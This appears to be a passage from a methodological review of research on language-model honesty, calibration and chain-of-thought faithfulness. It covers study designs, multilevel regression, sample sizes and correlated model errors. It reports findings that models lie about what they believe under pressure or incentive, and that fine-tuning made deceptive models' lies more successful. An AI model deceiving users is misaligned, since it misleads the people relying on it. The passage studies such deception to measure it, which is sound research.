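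*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well such tests identify unfaithful reasoning in single responses. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 responses from four models, and each test received a score from 0 to 100 that rose when it found unfaithful reasoning and fell when it raised false alarms. Inserting mistakes scored 52 on average on mathematics questions, where random guessing scored 25, and 41 on biology questions, where guessing scored 37. The experts looked for signs such as skipped steps and could not see the models' internal process, so some of the disagreement between the experts and the tests may reflect different ideas of faithfulness. Even so, the tests did worst on questions that require knowledge, the type that produced the −0.01.

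Single-question measures sometimes show a strong link. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) defined unfaithfulness as the share of a final answer's dependence on earlier steps that fell on steps that do not logically support it. Less certain answers tended to be less faithful in every model and dataset, with rank correlations between uncertainty and unfaithfulness from 0.33 to 0.80. This is the opposite of the relation between languages, but the two findings are compatible because a model can depend heavily on the wrong parts of its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness over the whole response, its link with uncertainty in the answer was no longer clear.

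### Only eight languages

The correlation of −0.97 is based on eight data points and depends most on two of them, Swahili and Yoruba. Over all questions, average confidence was 95% in Swahili and 93% in Yoruba, but between 97% and 99% in the other six languages. Two distant points can create a strong correlation even if the other six show none. The −0.97 also comes from the setting where confidence best explained the trend across languages. For the same type of question and faithfulness score, the absolute correlation averaged 0.64 over all alterations and measures of answer confidence.

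The test itself also varied by language. Another model was asked to make the one-word changes. It replaced a single word in 67% of English cases but in only about half of those in Bengali and Swahili, where it sometimes rewrote or cut much of the text. Larger changes would make answers look more dependent on reasoning. When Resck and colleagues controlled for the size of the change, the main score fell by 0.08 for each tenfold increase in text, down from 0.16, though the fall remained statistically significant.

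The mix of models also changed between languages. Aya gave usable answers to 99% of the questions in English and 4% in Yoruba, while Qwen's share of all usable answers rose from about a quarter to half. Without Aya and Llama, the fall per tenfold increase in text was 0.06. Replacing the reasoning with dots avoids the problem of faulty edits, but in that test, excluding the same two models shrank the fall from 0.15 to 0.01.

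An earlier study of mathematics problems in eleven languages also suggests that the amount of text is not the only influence. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put a wrong number into the last sentence of a model's reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 adopted the wrong number in 12% of cases in English, 59% in Chinese and 40% in Telugu. Chinese has far more text than Telugu, so if adoption simply fell as the amount of text rose, it would be lower in Chinese than in Telugu. However, the Reliance Hypothesis predicts no such trend for reasoning problems like these.

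### Predicting a language and predicting an answer

The result supports a prediction about whole languages. If small models like these are clearly less confident on knowledge questions in one language than in another, their answers in the first language will probably depend on the written reasoning more often. The prediction does not extend to reasoning questions. As the amount of text decreased, confidence fell at almost the same rate on both types of question, but only answers to knowledge questions showed more dependence on average after one-word changes. The prediction is also less reliable for some models. On knowledge questions, the average rank correlation between the amount of text and the main faithfulness score was between −0.36 and −0.51 for Aya, Gemma and Llama, but 0.04 for Qwen.

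The study doesn't support predictions about a single uncertain answer. Suppose a doctor asks a model two questions in Yoruba, and it gives one answer with 99% confidence and the other with 70%. The doctor has no reason to assume that the second answer depends more on the reasoning shown. To find out, someone would have to alter the reasoning behind each answer, preferably several times, because changing a single word may miss the step that matters.

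## Which evaluation designs answer which question

Resck and colleagues found different correlations between languages and within them because they analysed the same answers at both levels. Most of the other studies worked at one level, which limits the questions they can answer. The table compares the eight main cases:

| Case | One data point | What varied | What stayed fixed | Question it answers | Main threat |
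|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safetywashing* | A model | General capability | The tests | Do more capable models score higher on safety tests? | Some safety scores partly measure capability |
| Ren and colleagues, MASK | A model | Training compute | Facts and pressure | Do larger models lie more? | A model with no belief counts as honest |
| KnownLieBench | A conversation | Incentive or instruction to deceive | The model and the customer's rights | Does an incentive make a model lie about what it knows? | One check can't show how firm a belief is |
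| Yang and colleagues | A pair of models on one dataset | Size or thinking mode | Accuracy, by selection or weighting | Does a lead in calibration survive at equal accuracy? | The controls can penalise a well-calibrated model |
| Michael and colleagues, LifeEval | A question | Allowed margin of error | The model and the task | Does confidence fall as fast as the chance of being right? | Some models may remember the life tables |
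| Cacioli | An answer, then a model | Confidence, then accuracy | The questions | Is confidence more informative in more accurate models? | Grading errors that differ between models |
| Jackson and colleagues, AA-Omniscience | A model | Knowledge and caution together | The questions | Do models that know more guess less when they don't know? | Each model's rate covers different questions |
| Resck and colleagues | A language, then an answer | Language, then confidence | The models and the questions | Does low confidence go with dependence on written reasoning? | Only eight languages |

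KnownLieBench and LifeEval changed one feature of the task and kept the model the same, so they can attribute a change in behaviour to that feature. MASK compared models that developers had trained with different amounts of compute. A model trained with more compute often also has newer training data and different fine-tuning, and either could affect how often it lies.

### What a sound test needs

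To find out whether more accurate models are more honest, a tester needs many models from many developers, all answering the same questions. The honesty score should cover only questions on which the models have beliefs, ideally the same questions for every model. The tester should also score what models do rather than how they describe themselves. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires designed for people. Models with lower sexism scores tended to use more sexist language in reference letters.

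Testing whether a model is more honest where it is more accurate requires many questions on which its competence varies, asked repeatedly and under similar pressure, as in the test with graded beliefs. One model is enough if the conclusion is only about that model.

### One regression for both relations

A multilevel model is a regression for data that come in groups, such as many answers from each of many language models. It can estimate the between-model and within-model relations together:

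log-odds of an honest answer by model m on item i = constant + b(between) × m's mean accuracy + b(within) × (m's accuracy on i − m's mean accuracy) + model effect + item effect

An item is one question with its pressure prompt, and accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The parts work as follows:

- The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A 50% chance of an honest answer has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has 1 and an 88% chance has 2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the terms can't add up to an impossible probability.
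- The constant sets the overall level of honesty.
- b(between) measures how honesty differs between models with different mean accuracies, which is what a hospital choosing a model wants to know.
- b(within) measures how one model's honesty changes between items on which it is more or less accurate, which is what a doctor using that model wants to know.
- The model effect covers whatever else makes model m more or less honest than its mean accuracy predicts, such as honesty training.
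- The item effect covers whatever makes all models more or less honest on item i, such as an unusually tempting reason to lie.

Suppose the constant is −1, b(between) is 4, b(within) is −2, and the model and item effects are zero:

| Model's mean accuracy | Its accuracy on the item | Log-odds | Chance of an honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 73% |
| 70% | 50% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 70% | 1.8 | 86% |
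| 70% | 90% | 1.4 | 80% |

The more accurate model is more honest on average but least honest on the item it knows best. The invented models A, B and C showed the same pattern.

The regression treats the model effects as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the uncertainty in b(between) depends mainly on the number of models, not the number of answers.

Resck and colleagues instead gave each model its own constant. This suited their comparison of languages, but it would make b(between) impossible to estimate, because the constants would absorb every difference in mean accuracy between models. It is also useful to let b(within) vary by model, so that positive slopes in some models and negative slopes in others don't cancel out unnoticed.

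### How item effects handle difficulty

If the hardest questions in a test also had the most tempting pressure prompts, every model would be both less accurate and less honest on them. b(within) would then be positive even if competence had no effect on honesty. Including item effects removes the differences in honesty that all models share, so b(within) measures whether a model is unusually honest, compared with other models, on the items where it is unusually accurate. For example, if a model trained heavily on medical texts is unusually accurate on medical questions, we can test whether it is also unusually honest on them.

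This works only if the models have different strengths. If every model were 30 points less accurate on one item than on another, the item effects could explain the whole difference in honesty, and the data would contain no information about b(within).

A tester who treats item effects as random draws also assumes they are unrelated to accuracy, which is false in the example of the tempting prompts. Giving each item its own constant avoids this assumption. Resck and colleagues tried this because their models gave usable answers to 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, and the Yoruba questions with usable answers might have been easier or harder than average. In their main analysis, each tenfold drop in the amount of text raised dependence on one-word changes by 0.17 more on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions. With a constant for each question, the difference was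 0.11 and still statistically significant.

Item effects are less useful to a doctor who only wants to know which answers to trust. It doesn't matter to the doctor whether a model lies on a question because that model is weak there or because all models lie on it. A tester should therefore report b(within) without item effects when the goal is to predict a model's behaviour, and with them when the goal is to find out whether competence itself makes a difference.

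### Separate samples for competence and honesty

Testers estimate the model's accuracy on each item for the regression by asking the question neutrally. They also need neutral answers to establish what the model believes, so they can score its honesty. If they use the same answers for both, chance alone can create a correlation between accuracy and honesty.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time on every yes-or-no item, whether or not it is under pressure. It never lies, and its competence never varies. The tester takes one neutral answer per item, grades it for accuracy, and also treats it as the belief. Out of 100 items, the results would be:

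| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure agrees | Answer under pressure disagrees | Apparent honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80 items) | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Wrong (20 items) | 4 | 16 | 20% |

The model seems far more honest on the items it gets right, with a correlation of +0.51, even though nothing about it differs between items. If the tester used separate sets of neutral answers to measure competence and establish belief, the expected correlation would be zero. Requiring several neutral answers to agree, as MASK does, reduces the number of chance answers counted as beliefs but doesn't remove the error that the two measures share.

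Separate samples still leave noise in the accuracy estimates, which biases b(within) towards zero. Suppose a model's true accuracy averages about 70% and varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten neutral answers per item, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Only about half of the variance in measured accuracy then reflects true differences between items, so the estimated slope would be about half its true size. With 100 answers per item, more than 90% of the variance does.

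The same regression can test whether a model lies more readily about firm beliefs, if belief strength replaces accuracy. For calibration, the outcome could be each answer's confidence minus its correctness, without the log-odds. ECE can't be the outcome because it isn't defined for a single answer.

### How many models are enough

MASK's correlation of −0.60 between training compute and honesty comes from 27 models. An approximate 95% interval for it takes three steps:

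1. Convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly bell-shaped: ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = −0.693.
2. Add and subtract 1.96 / √(27 − 3) = 0.400, which gives −1.093 and −0.293.
3. Convert back, which gives −0.80 and −0.28.

The data are therefore consistent with anything from a strong negative relation to a fairly weak one. The true interval is probably a little wider, because the method is designed for ordinary correlations and MASK reports a rank correlation.

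The next table shows how large a correlation must be, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the interval around a correlation of 0.60:

| Models | Smallest significant correlation | 95% interval around 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | −0.85 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 14 | 0.53 | 0.10 to 0.86 |
| 17 | 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.84 |
| 27 | 0.38 | 0.28 to 0.80 |

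Şenol and colleagues found a correlation of +0.33 between restraint and calibration across 14 models, well short of the significance threshold of 0.53 for that number of models. Jung and colleagues reported three correlations between questionnaire scores that matched findings in people (0.47, 0.43 and −0.37), but none reaches the threshold of 0.48 for 17 models. They had predicted the direction of each correlation, which can justify a one-sided test. The threshold would then be 0.41, which the first two correlations would reach but −0.37 would not.

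For very small panels, a tester can calculate a p-value by counting the possible rankings. Resck and colleagues, who studied eight languages, recalculated their result for all 40,320 ways of assigning the amounts of text to the languages and counted how often it was at least as extreme as the real one. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders. One order gives a rank correlation of +1 and another gives −1, so the two-sided p-value of a perfect correlation is 2/24, or about 0.08.

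Even a perfect rank correlation across four models therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level. Cacioli found one between models' information scores and the accuracy they gained by answering only the half of the questions they were more confident about. That gain ranged from 17.4 points for Gemma 2 to 26.3 for Llama 3 Base. The correlation is plausible anyway, because both numbers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but a ranking of four models adds little evidence for it.

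A new test needs more models than the significance thresholds suggest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a tester needs about 29 independent models, or about 85 if the true correlation is 0.3.

### Models that are not independent

These calculations assume that each model is independent evidence. Models from the same family share training data, methods and sometimes parameters, so a sixth Qwen model adds less information than the first model from a new developer.

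*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. In multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another set of results from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In this larger set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture.

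More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. According to the regression for the 71 models, when two models from different companies both answered a question wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and about 52% of the time if both were one standard deviation below. Choosing one model from each leading company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent sample.

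Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this kind of similarity into an effective number of models. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives:

effective number = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

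Kohli's figure can't be applied directly to a between-model correlation, because it measures whether models make mistakes on the same questions. Two models could miss the same questions and still differ in how their average honesty relates to their average accuracy. But a similar formula gives a rough correction for families:

effective number = N / (1 + (k − 1) × s)

N is the number of models, k is the number per family, and s is the correlation between family members on one score multiplied by their correlation on the other. MASK's 27 models come from five families, an average of 5.4 per family. Suppose models in a family correlate at 0.7 in honesty and 0.2 in training compute. Then s is 0.14, the effective number of models is about 17, and the interval around −0.60 widens to −0.84 to −0.16. If they also correlated at 0.7 in compute, the effective number would be about 9 and the interval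 would run from −0.91 to +0.14.

The lower similarity in compute is probably more realistic, because several families include both small and large models. A tester can check whether the result holds by adding a family effect to the regression or by leaving out one family at a time. With only five families, though, any estimate of how much families differ will be rough.

Similar mistakes also bias the scores when one language model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers as the answer key and found that this judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20, and a stronger one is right on all 80 and ten more. When the judge and another model are both wrong, they give the same answer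 60% of the time. The judge would then give the weaker model 72% instead of 60% and the stronger one 86% instead of 90%, shrinking the gap between them from 30 points to 14.

MASK is less exposed to this problem because its judge does not decide whether an answer is correct.

### Training a model further or letting it think longer

A between-model correlation compares models that already exist, and a within-model correlation compares questions put to an unchanged model. Neither predicts what will happen when a developer changes the model. MASK's results include two pairs of related models that illustrate this. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, and Alibaba built QwQ 32B from Qwen2.5 32B. R1 and QwQ had extra training to reason at length before answering. All figures are percentages:

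| Model | Accuracy | Lies | Honest answers | Lies as a share of clear statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.6 | 53.5 | 20.8 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.6 | 42.9 | 24.7 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.7 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 60 |
| QwQ 32B | 49.2 | 25.2 | 20.3 | 55 |

Across all the models, more accurate models tended to lie more. But R1 was more accurate than V3 and lied less. QwQ was less accurate than Qwen2.5 and also lied less, mainly because it made far fewer clear statements about things it had a belief on. The models in each pair differ in several parts of their training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one part.

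The effect of an intervention can also depend on the model. Ren and colleagues trained small add-ons that shifted a model's internal activity towards the patterns it showed when told to be honest. This raised the honesty score by 6.6 points for Llama 2 7B and 13.1 points for Llama 2 13B. Instructing the models to be honest helped the 7B model more than the 13B model.

Counting lies can miss part of an intervention's effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, fine-tuning models on conversations selected by how well the customer was deceived didn't clearly change how often they lied under an incentive, but it made their lies more successful in conversations where they had been told to be honest.

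Accuracy can also change without training, as when Cacioli raised the temperature. A higher temperature does not remove anything a model has learned, so lowering accuracy this way may have different consequences from lowering it by training less.

Longer reasoning seems to go with better calibration, but much of the evidence compares different models. On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six. Their overconfidence also rose much more slowly with difficulty (an average slope of 0.17, against 0.73). But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues grouped with the other six, had the same slope as o3.

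Yang and colleagues came closer to an experiment by running the same Qwen3 models with and without thinking. Controlling for accuracy reversed the calibration ranking of the two modes in up to 60% of comparisons for stated confidence. They concluded that some of the apparent benefit of thinking came from better answers. The uncontrolled scores are more useful for deciding whether to turn thinking on, because better answers are part of what thinking provides. Researchers need the controls to test whether thinking also makes a model better at judging its own answers.

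To isolate the effect of further training, a developer could train some copies of a model on new facts and other copies for equally long on text without those facts, then test all of them under the same pressure. Learning new facts gives a model more beliefs to lie about, so the main comparison should use only facts that every copy believed before this training. To test the effect of thinking time, a researcher could randomly vary the time allowed for each question while keeping the model and the questions the same. Repeating either experiment with models from different developers would show how far the result generalises.

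### What to report

A study of accuracy and honesty or calibration should report the following:

- The between-model and within-model correlations separately, with the number of models and items behind each. Each model's own within-model correlation should appear too.
- Honesty over all items and over only those where the model had a belief. Separate counts of honest answers, lies, evasions and missing beliefs allow readers to calculate the rate with any denominator they prefer.
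- Results at each level of difficulty, using the same levels for every model. The answers that determine an item's difficulty should not also determine a model's score on it.
- The grader's error rate for each model, based on answers that people have checked. If people check 100 answers per model and find that the grader is wrong on 10%, the 95% interval is still about 6 percentage points either way.
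- Intervals that reflect the choice of models as well as the choice of questions. To calculate them, a tester can repeatedly draw whole families at random and recompute the correlation. The study should also state which models the sample is meant to represent, because, as Jung and colleagues point out, researchers have not settled what a sample of language models should look like.
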